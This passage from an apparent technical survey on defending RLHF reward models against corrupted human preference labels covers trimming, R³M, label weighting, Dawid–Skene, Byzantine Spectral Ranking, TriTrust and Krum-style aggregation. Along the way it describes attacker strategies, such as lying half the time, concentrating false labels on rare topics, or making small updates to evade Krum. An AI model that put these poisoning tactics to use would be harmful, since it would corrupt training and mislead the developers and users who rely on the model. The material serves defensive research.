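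The constants matter in practice. In the same ten-feature example, the assumptions allow rewards between −3.2 and 3.2, so a policy can lose at most 6.3. The √ε bound grows with d^(3/2), where d is the number of features. At ε = 1%, it is 31.6 × 0.1 = 3.2 before other constants, or about half the maximum loss, which is a weak guarantee. Lowering the bound to 0.32 would require ε = 0.01%. The √ε result also needs on the order of d⁴/ε² comparisons, which is 100 million at ε = 1%. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations, in a grid world, and leave language models to future work.

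*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends trimming to several interacting agents, such as autonomous vehicles, with a separate preference recorded for each. The goal is an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. With n agents, the total gain still available from such changes is of order nε, up to a slowly growing factor, if the data cover everything. It is of order n√ε if the data cover only an equilibrium and single-agent departures from it. Both results are intractable to compute, so the paper also gives a faster algorithm that reaches the √ε rate for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents' choices may be correlated.

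### A penalized offset for each comparison

Trimming either keeps a comparison or drops it. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, reduce the influence of suspicious comparisons instead. Their method, R³M, gives each comparison its own offset, a number that can account for a surprising answer without any change to the reward:

P(recorded answer i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m_i + δ_i))

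Here m_i is the reward of the response that the labeler chose minus the reward of the one they rejected, and δ_i is the offset. An offset of zero gives the usual Bradley–Terry model. If a labeler chose a response whose reward is 2 lower than that of the rejected one, the probability of that choice is 12% under the usual model, and an offset of 3 raises it to 73%.

With unlimited offsets, the model could explain every answer without learning any reward. R³M therefore charges a penalty of λ|δ_i|, with λ between 0 and 1. For a given reward, the best offset is

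δ_i = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − m_i)

Training alternates between this formula and an ordinary update of the reward model, which adds negligible computation. This procedure caps how hard any comparison can pull on the reward. In ordinary fitting, the pull equals one minus the probability of the recorded answer, which is 0.88 for the surprising answer above and 0.12 for an answer that favors a response whose reward is 2 higher. With λ = 0.3, no pull can exceed 0.3, so the surprising answer pulls 2.5 times as hard as the expected one instead of about 7 times. The same cap applies to honest labelers with unusual taste and to those who lie. Enough false labels can still change the reward, because each one keeps some influence.

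Bukharin and colleagues prove an error bound for a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and responses, each with its own reward. If s of n comparisons are corrupted and there are k rewards to learn, the average squared error on the compared pairs is at most a constant times

s/n + k/n

More data always shrinks k/n, but it shrinks s/n only if the number of corrupted comparisons grows more slowly than the dataset. If 1% of comparisons are corrupted, s/n stays at 0.01 regardless of the dataset's size. If s grows like √n, then as the dataset grows from 1 million to 100 million comparisons, s rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and s/n falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. The method is consistent, meaning that its estimate converges to the true reward, only when the corrupted share goes to zero. A better proof couldn't remove this condition in general, because when a constant share of labels is adversarial,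 every method has some error that more data can't eliminate.

The bound also assumes that the true offsets stay below a fixed limit, and its constant grows exponentially with that limit. On a pair with a true difference of 1.1, an offset of 5 makes the wrong answer 98% likely. Allowing offsets that large raises the constant above 20,000.

The theorem doesn't show that fitting offsets helps, either. Its proof uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the formulas above. At that value, the penalty on a nonzero offset always exceeds the offset's gain in log-likelihood, so every fitted offset is zero and R³M becomes ordinary fitting. The same guarantee therefore applies to ordinary fitting, which makes no correction for corrupted comparisons.

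Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M by training three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper) on comparisons generated from a known reward. They corrupted the labels in three ways: adding randomness that mostly affects close pairs, judging each clip mainly by its final moments, and reversing the labels on the clearest pairs. They scored each policy as a fraction of what training on the true reward achieves. At the highest level of randomness, R³M raised HalfCheetah's score from 0.79 to 0.89 and Ant's from 0.53 to 0.66. It beat ordinary training in every setting but one, although the results often varied widely between runs.

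Ordinary training and R³M both did poorly when a quarter of the labels were wrong and all the errors fell on the clearest pairs, so a developer can't assume that lies about obvious cases are harmless. HalfCheetah scored 0.09 with ordinary training and 0.21 with R³M, and Hopper scored 0.08 and 0.16. Wu found the opposite with language models, where errors on clear pairs did much less harm than errors on close ones. Differences between the setups could explain this. The robots' reward models were small networks trained from scratch, and each new policy supplied the next batch of clips, so a wrong reward could also lead to worse data. Wu started from pretrained models and used a fixed dataset.

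Bukharin and colleagues combined R³M with direct preference optimization to train Llama-2 7B. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained model's responses with those of the model before preference training, on 800 prompts for each of two tasks. Adding R³M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summarizing Reddit posts. With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so gains of four points are promising but not conclusive. A simpler method, which trains once, discards the comparisons that fit poorly and trains again, did slightly better on summaries (62.6%) but used twice as much training compute.

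These gains came on datasets that nobody had deliberately corrupted. R³M gave a nonzero offset to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons, and Claude 3 agreed with the labels less often on those comparisons than on the rest. The offsets therefore seem to pick out doubtful labels, but the percentages don't measure corruption, because a lower penalty would produce more nonzero offsets. None of the experiments included an attacker who knew the method and chose labels to defeat it.

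### Limiting each label's influence before it arrives

Trimming and R³M assess a comparison by how surprising its label is, so they can treat honest disagreement as lying. In online learning, the algorithm selects each comparison before requesting its label, so it can set the label's weight in advance. Ni and Lai (2026) do this in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, adapting the idea from Di, He and Gu and keeping the same budget of at most C flipped labels over T rounds.

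In each round, the algorithm runs one policy and asks a labeler to compare the outcome with a fixed reference. It works as follows:

1. Fit a reward to the weighted comparisons so far, and work out the range of rewards that are still plausible.
2. Run the policy that would do best under the most favorable plausible reward.
3. Compute an uncertainty score u, which is high if earlier comparisons reveal little about the features of this outcome.
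4. Give the comparison a weight of 1 if u is below a threshold χ, and χ/u otherwise. Then collect the label.

Step 2 is optimistic because an online algorithm can test a promising but uncertain policy and learn from the result. Pessimism suits a fixed dataset, where the algorithm can't collect the missing comparisons.

The weights matter because a false label does the most damage where there is little other evidence. Roughly, u is 1 for an outcome unlike any seen before and falls to about 0.1 after 100 similar comparisons. If χ is 0.1, a label on the familiar outcome counts in full and a label on the new one counts for a tenth. Each flip can then widen the range of plausible rewards by at most χ, and C flips by at most χC. However, the algorithm also learns slowly from honest labels about new kinds of outcome. A larger C requires a smaller χ, which slows learning further.

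Ni and Lai measure success by regret, the total reward lost over all T rounds compared with always using the best policy. For expected reward, and ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that

regret ≤ d√T/κ + dC/κ

Here d is the number of features, and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. In the Bradley–Terry model, κ is at most 1/4, and it is much smaller if some comparisons have an almost unanimous favorite. The d√T/κ term is present even when every label is honest, and the flips add the dC/κ term.

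Over T = 10,000 rounds, √T is 100. If C is also 100, learning and corruption contribute equally to the bound, and regret is at most 200 × d/κ. If C is 1,000, corruption contributes ten times as much as learning, and the bound rises to 1,100 × d/κ. With four features and κ = 0.2, d/κ is 20, so the two bounds are 4,000 and 22,000. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can have regret above 20,000. Even with only four features, the bound is therefore uninformative when the adversary can flip 10% of the labels.

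If the adversary corrupts a constant share of labels, regret grows in proportion to T. At 1%, C is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 10,000 after a million, while √T grows only from 100 to 1,000. Once corruption dominates, average regret per round levels off at about 0.01 × d/κ. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. When 55% of labels favor the better response, flipping 5% of all labels produces a tie. An adversary with 100 flips can therefore hide which response is better for about 2,000 comparisons, and one with 1,000 flips can hide it for all 10,000 rounds. If the adversary can flip 5% indefinitely, the algorithm can never identify the better response and keeps losing reward at a steady rate.

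False labels do even more harm if the developer cares mainly about bad outcomes. Ni and Lai mainly study the average reward over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst fifth. For the worst fifth, the loss from learning the reward from honest labels rises by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.2, but the loss from flipped labels rises by a factor of 5, because errors in the estimated reward can concentrate on the outcomes in that fifth.

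Ni and Lai tested the method on a toy problem with nine possible policies, 6,000 rounds and 20 flipped labels, using the worst fifth of outcomes as the objective. Its average regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 across four kinds of attack. Regret was about twice as high for a version that allowed for corruption but weighted all labels equally. At the levels of corruption tested, protection did more to make the uncertainty estimates reliable than to improve decisions. An unprotected version sometimes had less regret than both protected versions, because it didn't use rounds to explore rewards that only a corrupted dataset would make plausible. But with 80 flips, its range of plausible rewards failed to contain the true reward throughout the run in every trial.

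### Whether the assumptions hold in practice

Trimming needs ε as an input, and Ni and Lai's weights need an upper limit on C. Setting the limit too low leaves the method vulnerable to corruption, and setting it too high wastes honest data. The regret bound depends on the limit the developer supplies, so a limit of 1,000 flips gives the same guarantee whether the adversary makes 1,000 flips or none. R³M needs a value for λ instead of ε. In the robot experiments, Bukharin and colleagues chose such settings by the returns of the resulting policies, which a developer with only human feedback can't measure directly.

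The comparisons alone don't reveal the corrupted share, since false votes and honest dissent can look the same. Showing labelers their recorded answers may not help much. In another part of Wu's study, 50 online workers chose between pairs of responses and then had to justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed them the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. They objected only 9% of the time. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, so professional labelers with a better interface might notice more often. Still, a labeler's confirmation is weak evidence that nobody altered the label.

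Privacy protection can make a given amount of corruption more harmful. Suppose each labeler's device flips the answer with a known probability of 25% before sending it, so that no single answer reveals what the labeler thinks. If a share p of labelers prefers A, the developer expects 0.25 + 0.5p of the answers to favor A, and recovers p by subtracting 0.25 and doubling the result. An attacker who alters 5% of the answers after the devices have sent them can therefore shift the estimate of p by 10 percentage points. If the attacker alters them before the devices randomize them, the shift is at most 5 points, because the random flips halve the effect of the changes before the developer doubles it. The developer therefore needs to know both how much corruption there is and where in the process it happens.

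The guarantees of Mandal and colleagues and of Ni and Lai assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the developer specifies in advance. A neural reward model instead learns its features from the same comparisons that the attacker may have corrupted. Nika and colleagues write that they know of no robust likelihood methods for rewards beyond generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that their analysis extends to neural networks when the reward is smooth, but they prove it only for a finite table of rewards. The choice of model can also matter. In Wu's results, Gemma tolerated twice as many random swaps as DeBERTa, but the two models differ in design as well as size, so this doesn't establish that larger models are generally more robust.

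All three defenses assume a preference model that relates rewards to honest answers. Sincere answers that depart from this model count toward ε, the fraction of comparisons a defense allows to be corrupted. A developer who expects 1% of comparisons to be malicious might need to set ε at 10% because another 9% come from sincere people whom the model describes badly. Some methods still help when the model is wrong. R³M raised HalfCheetah's score from 0.69 to 0.79 in the most severe test with robot labels that favored the final moments of each clip, even though the wrong rule produced all of those labels.

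**Adequate coverage.** Mandal and colleagues' full-coverage result requires a coverage score of at least 5ε in the least-covered direction of feature space. Some such condition is necessary because an attacker can otherwise overwrite all the data on a rare topic, as with the 40 comparisons about a drug's safe dose. Coverage can also get worse during training, as the policy moves toward responses unlike those that labelers compared. A developer can check which features the collected comparisons contain, but the guarantees require coverage in the data before the attack, and an attacker who alters recorded outputs can change the result of this check. Even if the outputs are unaltered, good average coverage does little to stop an attacker who concentrates false labels on a few prompts.

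## Weighting or removing labelers by their record

The methods so far don't use the identity of the person who made each comparison. Knowing who gave each label adds a lot of information. Suppose that on each of 40 pairs, 75% of honest labelers would pick the better response. A single vote for the worse response is weak evidence that the labeler is adversarial. But over all 40 pairs, an honest labeler picks the better response about 30 times, and someone who reverses every honest answer picks it about 10 times. Chance moves either count by only about 3, so the two records are easy to tell apart.

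The developer hired labelers because they don't know which response is better, so they can't directly check how accurate each labeler is. They can either include some questions with known answers or work out each labeler's reliability by comparing the labelers' answers with one another.

### Gold questions and the Dawid–Skene model

A gold question is one whose answer the developer already knows. Many crowdsourcing platforms test workers on gold questions by default, as Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues report in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), but the questions are costly and often unavailable. If each labeler judges 100 pairs, 20 gold questions take up a fifth of the budget. A pass mark of 14 out of 20 would also fail about 9% of labelers who are right 80% of the time and pass about 6% of those who guess at random.

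Gold questions also tend to be easy, because they need an answer that nobody would dispute. In a dataset where workers judged which of two faces was older, the gold questions were pairs with a large age gap. Close pairs of chatbot responses have no agreed answer, yet Wu found that errors on close pairs did the most harm to language reward models. A gold test therefore measures how someone behaves on obvious pairs, and they may behave differently on close ones.

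A developer can estimate how reliable labelers are from how often they agree, without knowing any correct answers. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal make independent mistakes and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Ann and Bob then agree on 74% of questions (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), Ann and Cal on 66%, and Bob and Cal on 62%. The developer can recover the accuracies from these three rates alone. A labeler's margin over chance is twice their accuracy minus 1. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two labelers' margins, which is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. Ann's margin is therefore √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so her accuracy is 90%. The same rates also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, so the developer must assume that most labelers do better than chance.

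Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for larger crowds in 1979. Their model gives each labeler a confusion matrix, a table of how often the labeler gives each answer when each answer is the true one. This captures more than overall accuracy. Suppose a labeler says A in 95% of cases where A is better and B in 65% of cases where B is better. This labeler's vote for B is strong evidence, because it is 13 times as likely when B is better as when A is better (65% against 5%). A vote for A is only 2.7 times as likely when A is better as when B is better (95% against 35%).

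The usual fitting procedure, expectation–maximization, alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the labelers:

1. Start with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate each labeler's confusion matrix by comparing their votes with the current answers.
3. Recompute the probability of each answer, giving each vote the weight its labeler's matrix implies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

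Suppose one labeler with 90% accuracy votes for A and two with 60% accuracy vote for B. The odds in favor of A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, so the model picks A although the majority picked B. If a labeler is right only 20% of the time, their vote for B multiplies the odds of A by 4, so the model can use a consistent liar's answers too.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares Dawid–Skene with majority voting in simulations with three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often, and about three points more often when no annotator was adversarial. A simpler scheme that weighted votes by a single reliability score did no better than majority voting at three votes per item. With three votes, one must outweigh the other two to change the majority result, which rarely happens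 unless the weights can grow large.

Expectation–maximization can settle on a poor solution depending on where it starts, and gold questions can help with this. *VGGSounder* (2025), which presents a dataset of labeled videos, fixed the answers to the gold questions during fitting and used each annotator's errors on them to initialize that annotator's confusion matrix.

The model also assumes that honest labelers' mistakes are independent given the true answer. Ten accounts that copy one another break this assumption, so their agreement looks like ten separate confirmations. Traganitis and Giannakis look for labelers whose agreement rates don't fit the model, then merge the suspected adversaries' answers into a single vote.

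### Reliability estimates on preference data

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to comparisons of chatbot responses. They allowed three answers (A, B or a tie), estimated a confusion matrix for each annotator, and gave more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. One of their datasets, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators. With Llama-3-8B and direct preference optimization, the win rate on a benchmark of hard user requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

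Much of the method's effect comes from discarding contested comparisons. It classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties and dropped them from training, compared with 12% classed as ties under equal weighting. Sincere annotators probably disagreed on some of these. Most of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had judged very few comparisons, so a low score was weak evidence of bad faith.

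Huang and colleagues note that very few public datasets have several annotations per comparison. Their second dataset doesn't include annotator identities, so they used each annotation's position in the list instead, which may combine several people's answers into one record. Liu and colleagues likewise describe the standard setup as one label from one annotator per comparison, which leaves no other vote to check the label against.

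*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) handles this case by checking each label against the model in training. If the model gives the labeler's choice a probability p of being the better response, and the labeler is correct with probability η, then the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose the model gives the response a labeler chose a 30% chance of being better. If the labeler is 90% reliable, the label has a 79% chance of being correct. If the labeler is 60% reliable, the chance is 39%. The algorithm uses these probabilities as weights in training, then resets each labeler's reliability to the average probability that their labels are correct. This needs only one label per comparison, but an error in the model can spread to the reliability scores, because labelers who contradict the model lose influence over it.

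### Byzantine Spectral Ranking

The Dawid–Skene model assumes each labeler behaves in a certain way, which an adversarial labeler need not do. Datar and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds whatever the corrupted voters do. Their algorithm, Byzantine Spectral Ranking, removes suspicious votes and then applies Rank-Centrality, a standard ranking method.

Rank-Centrality simulates a random walk over the responses. From response i, the walk moves to response j with a probability proportional to the share of votes that j won against i. The walk spends more time at responses that win often, and each response's estimated weight is the share of time the walk spends there. If A wins 75% of its votes against B, the walk spends three times as long at A as at B, which matches the Bradley–Terry weights of 3 and 1.

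Reversed votes distort these weights. If 20% of voters always choose B, A's expected share drops from 75% to 60%, and the estimated ratio of weights drops from 3 to 1.5. Datar and colleagues prove that, for some true weights, if a constant share of voters always choose the weaker object, the error doesn't shrink as the numbers of objects and votes grow. Those voters don't need to see anyone else's votes. In a simulation with 200 objects, the ranking was close to random once about 30% of voters voted this way.

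To remove suspicious voters, Byzantine Spectral Ranking looks at one response at a time. For a response i that competes against d others, it works as follows:

1. Choose k voters at random, and have each compare i with all d of its opponents.
2. Assign a plus or minus sign to each opponent. There are 2^d possible patterns of signs.
3. For each pattern, score each voter by counting their votes for i against plus opponents and subtracting their votes for i against minus opponents.
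4. Flag voters whose score is far from the median score for that pattern.
5. If the number of flagged voters exceeds a preset limit, discard those voters' comparisons of i.

After doing this for every response, the algorithm runs Rank-Centrality on the remaining votes.

The patterns catch voters whose totals look normal. Suppose response i is better than 10 of its opponents and worse than the other 10, and honest voters pick the better response 75% of the time. An honest voter chooses i about 7.5 times against the weaker opponents and 2.5 times against the stronger ones, for a total of 10. A voter who always picks the worse response chooses i only against the 10 stronger opponents, also for a total of 10. A pattern with plus signs on the weaker opponents and minus signs on the stronger ones gives the honest voter a score of about 5 and the other voter a score of −10. Honest scores typically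 vary by only about 2.

The algorithm doesn't know which opponents are weaker, so it tries every pattern. The median is a safe reference point because most voters are honest. A corrupted voter can avoid removal by staying close to the median on every pattern, but then they can't push the results far in any direction. The harm such voters can do per comparison shrinks as d grows, so the error can approach zero even when a constant share of voters is corrupted. This is impossible when the developer has only vote counts.

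### How many labels the guarantee requires

The theorem covers any corrupted share of voters up to (1 − γ)/2, where γ measures how far the share is below one half. It requires

k ≥ 18 · d_max / γ²

Here k is the number of labels on each comparison, and d_max is the largest number of opponents any response has. If the corrupted share is 25%, γ is 0.5, so with d_max = 20 the requirement is 18 × 20 / 0.25 = 1,440 labels per comparison. The cost rises quickly near one half, where honest voters barely outnumber corrupted ones and a random sample can easily have a corrupted majority:

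| Corrupted share of labelers | γ | Labels per comparison when d_max = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 563 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1,440 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 9,000 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 900,000 |

In practice, preference datasets have one label per comparison, or at most a few. Collecting 1,440 labels for each of the 160,800 Anthropic comparisons that Wu used would take about 232 million labels. Each response would also need many more opponents, since preference data often have only two responses per prompt. Even the assumed twenty opponents are too few for the theorem, which requires an average of at least 53 when there are 200 responses, before accounting for a further constant.

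These are worst-case constants from a proof, and they overstate what the method needs against simple attacks. Because of them, meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. With 20 opponents and 1,440 labels per comparison, the theorem's upper bound on the relative error is at least 289, whereas giving every response the same weight has a relative error below 1. The proof's cutoff in step 4 would be about 43 points from the median, but scores on 20 comparisons span only 20 points, so the algorithm would never flag anyone.

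Datar and colleagues acknowledge this problem, calculating that the cutoff in a faster version of the algorithm has no effect until there are about 10²¹ objects. The faster version splits each response's opponents into small groups and checks the patterns within each group. Splitting 20 opponents into groups of seven, seven and six reduces the number of patterns from about a million to 320.

For their experiments, they replaced the cutoff with a much lower one that the theorem doesn't cover. With 200 objects and 100 votes on each pair, the modified algorithm had lower errors than Rank-Centrality under all four attacks they tried. The most effective attack against it had every corrupted voter follow the same arbitrary ranking, and even then its error was about half that of Rank-Centrality. At 25% corruption, the theorem would have required more than 7,600 votes per pair in this setup, but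 100 can be enough against these particular attacks. The experiments don't show what an attacker could do by designing votes around the lower cutoff.

Datar and colleagues also tested their algorithm on 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, adding simulated attackers. The algorithm usually beat Rank-Centrality, but its advantage in ordering the sushi was small because several kinds were about equally popular. They chose complete rankings because most datasets don't identify voters or ask one voter to compare the same object with many others.

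### Trusting, ignoring or inverting each labeler

A developer can reverse consistent liars' answers instead of removing the liars. Hosseini and colleagues do this with TriTrust-PBRL, a method for preference-based reinforcement learning. It learns the trust values in their extended Bradley–Terry model together with a neural reward model.

Training adjusts each labeler's trust score according to how well their answers match the current reward. The score rises if the labeler usually picks the response with the higher reward, and falls below zero if they usually pick the other one. If their answers are unrelated to the reward, the score tends toward zero. The score then determines how much the labeler's answers affect the reward, and in which direction.

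The trust values are only right if the reward is, and the reward in turn depends on the trust values. A reward that starts out reversed would make honest labelers seem dishonest, and training would then reinforce the mistake. TriTrust-PBRL avoids this by starting with equal trust for every labeler and a reward of zero for every outcome. The first update is then close to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, in which three honest labelers outweigh one who gives reversed answers, so the reward gets roughly the right direction before the trust values separate.

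Hosseini and colleagues tested this with simulated labelers, each of whom judged 256 pairs that nobody else judged. They trained on each mixture with 200 random seeds and counted how often the learned reward had the correct orientation:

| Labelers | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts with large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
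| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

The 0% result comes from the sign ambiguity, since the method orients the reward to agree with the larger group of labelers. The random start did badly with a reliable majority because it gave the reward a direction before any labeler had influenced it. The reward doesn't have to start at exactly zero, since smaller random values, typical of a neural network's default settings, led to the correct orientation in at least 92% of runs where reliable labelers outnumbered adversarial ones.

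They then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, random and adversarial labelers. Starting from zero, the method found the correct orientation in about 99% of runs when reliable labelers outnumbered adversarial ones. Results were near chance when the two groups were equal, and the reward was usually reversed when adversarial labelers were more numerous. Random labelers had little effect on this threshold, so reliable labelers need not be a majority of the crowd. For example, four reliable labelers can outweigh three adversarial ones when another three answer at random. Results near the threshold were less consistent, however, when many labelers were random.

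In the robot-control experiments, four simulated labelers compared clips of robot behavior, and one of them reversed the honest preferences. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, a policy trained with TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. PEBBLE, which uses the same training method but weights all labelers equally, stayed near zero. RIME, which filters suspicious comparisons, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate. On a simulated running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, and the best alternative scored 570. The gaps were smaller when the fourth labeler answered at random instead. RIME doesn't use labelers' identities, so these results mainly show how much it helps to know who made each comparison when one labeler consistently lies.

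A labeler who consistently gives the wrong answer can be more useful than one who guesses. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, the average score was 533 with two reliable labelers, two random ones and one adversary, but 263 when a third random labeler replaced the adversary. The advantage appeared in three of four matched tests and disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Reversing every answer is therefore a poor strategy against this method for an attacker who doesn't control a majority.

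### Labelers who lie only some of the time

A labeler who wants to deny the developer information does better by lying half the time than by lying every time. Suppose A's reward is 1.1 higher than B's, so an honest labeler picks A 75% of the time and one who always reverses the honest answer picks A 25% of the time. A labeler who does each with equal probability picks A 50% of the time, like a coin flip. The best-fitting trust value for that labeler is zero, so the method ignores their answers.

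If the labeler lies a quarter of the time, they pick A in 62.5% of cases. The best-fitting trust is then about 0.46, which reduces the labeler's influence but keeps its direction. Inversion helps only if someone lies more than half the time, because a single trust value describes the average of a person's honest and false answers. In simulations by Hosseini and colleagues, trust was likewise near zero for labelers who lied half the time and slightly positive for those who lied a quarter of the time. These simulations had three reliable labelers and one who lied part of the time, and the reward had the correct orientation in every run. A fixed trust value also doesn't protect against someone who builds up a good record and then lies only on a few chosen prompts.

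*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) limits each labeler's total deviation from honest feedback rather than assigning a fixed reliability, so a labeler's behavior can change over time. In each round, the deviation is the gap between the labeler's probability of preferring one outcome and the honest probability. For each of the M labelers, these gaps may add up to at most ω over all T rounds. A labeler who turns an honest probability of 75% into 25% deviates by 0.5, so ω = 50 allows 100 such reversals.

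Their algorithm weights comparisons to limit the effect of these deviations, and its total regret grows as √(T/M) + ω, ignoring constants and logarithms. Pooling all labels with equal weight can lead to regret of order ω√T, up to a maximum of order T. With 10,000 rounds, four labelers and ω = 50, the two expressions equal 100 and 5,000. Raising the number of labelers to 100 reduces √(T/M) from 50 to 10 but leaves ω unchanged, because every labeler might deviate in the same direction. The limit applies to each labeler individually, so the guarantee is of little use if even one labeler lies throughout.

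### Results from real crowds

Shejole and colleagues tested a similar method, BoRaEM, on judgments by real people. BoRaEM also learns a positive or negative reliability for each worker, but it ranks a fixed list of items instead of training a reward model. In their larger dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two faces is older, so the true order is known.

On the original data, BoRaEM ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The gain may be small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed gold questions. Shejole and colleagues then added simulated workers who answered at random, always chose the same side, or reversed the correct answer. BoRaEM and two closely related methods were the most robust as these workers increased to 44.4% of the crowd, while the ordinary model's ranking became much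 worse.

In simulations without adversarial workers, methods that estimated worker reliability did slightly worse than simpler ones when comparisons were scarce and each worker's record was short. BoRaEM's convergence result also requires far more data than these datasets contain, because the number of comparisons must be proportional to the number of workers times the number of items. For the face data, that product is 37 million, about 150 times the number of comparisons available, even before including the constants.

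### Combining one estimate per labeler

A third approach fits a separate reward to each labeler's comparisons and combines the fitted rewards. Each reward is a vector of parameters, so the developer can look for vectors that lie far from the rest. Most work on this idea comes from federated learning, where each participant trains on their own data and sends only model updates to a central server. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) describes two of the main rules for combining these updates.

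The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Because it uses distances rather than squared distances, one remote vector can't dominate it the way it can dominate an average. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median.

Krum instead selects one of the submitted vectors. With n participants, of whom at most f are corrupted, it gives each vector θᵢ the score

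s(θᵢ) = sum of ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 vectors θⱼ nearest to θᵢ

and returns the vector with the lowest score. Suppose seven labelers each provide an estimate of how much accuracy should count in the reward. The five honest estimates are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, and two corrupted labelers both submit −5. The average is −0.63, so the reward would penalize accuracy. The median is 1.0. Krum compares each estimate with its three nearest neighbors and also chooses 1.0, with a score of 0.09.

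If the corrupted labelers submit 0.7 instead, Krum does worse than averaging. It picks the estimate of 0.8, which has the lowest score, 0.06, because it lies close to both false estimates. The honest average is 1.12, so 0.8 is further off than 1.0, the average of all seven estimates. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) points out that robust aggregation assumes that false updates lie far from honest ones, and an attacker can violate this assumption by making small changes.

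Small errors can build up over many rounds of training. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes research showing that attackers can steer training under both Krum and the geometric median toward a model that performs badly, even though training appears to converge. Bulyan, a rule designed in response, first applies a method such as Krum and then requires a majority of vectors to agree on each coordinate.

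The corrupted share these rules tolerate depends on the rule and on how the server uses it. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) combines each rule with bucketing, which averages the updates in small random groups before applying the rule. With bucketing, the geometric median is guaranteed to tolerate corrupted shares up to one half, and Krum up to one quarter. That work trains policies on ordinary rewards. *FedSecurity* (2023) includes both rules among its defenses for federated language models, but applications to federated preference learning are hard to find.

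The approach probably suits hospitals or companies that pool large sets of comparisons better than it suits individual labelers. Workers in the face dataset made about 61 comparisons each, too few to determine a reward with 100 features, let alone the parameters of a neural network. Honest estimates would be so scattered that a false one wouldn't stand out. According to the survey, the guarantees also assume that participants' data come from the same distribution. If one hospital's staff prefer brief answers and another's prefer thorough ones, their honest estimates will differ widely, and Krum will return only one participant's estimate.

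## Using a small trusted set when most labelers are adversarial

If honest labelers aren't a majority, the developer can't find the right reward by trusting the larger group, but a few judgments from a trusted person can identify it. Suppose two rewards fit the comparisons equally well, and one is the reverse of the other. The developer asks a trusted expert to judge 11 pairs on which honest people pick the better response 75% of the time. Even if the expert is no more accurate than that, the majority of the 11 answers will favor the right reward about 97% of the time. Eleven judgments are far too few to train a reward model, but here the developer only needs them to choose between two candidates already learned from the crowd's data.

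### Listing candidates and choosing among them

Charikar and colleagues split the problem into two steps, producing candidate answers and choosing one. In list-decodable learning, an algorithm receives data of which only a share α is honest and returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to have an error below some limit. In semi-verified learning, the algorithm also receives a trusted set, a small number of data points known to be honest, and returns a single answer. The trusted points must come from the same distribution as the honest data, so an expert supplying them would have to judge the same kinds of pairs as the honest labelers, by the same standard.

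An algorithm that produces a list of candidate answers can be turned directly into one that uses a trusted set, by using the trusted points to choose from the list. The number of trusted points required is proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 1,000 candidates needs only three times as many as a list of 10. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to choose when each candidate is an estimate of a mean. For every two candidates that are far apart, the algorithm checks which is closer to the average of the trusted points, and it returns a candidate that is closer in all of its comparisons.

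The conversion also works in reverse. Suppose three trusted points would be enough to compute a good answer, but the developer has none. If a quarter of the untrusted data is honest, a random group of three points will be entirely honest about once in 64 draws. The developer can compute an answer from each of a few hundred random groups, and at least one of those answers is almost certain to be good.

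### Why the list needs about 1/α candidates

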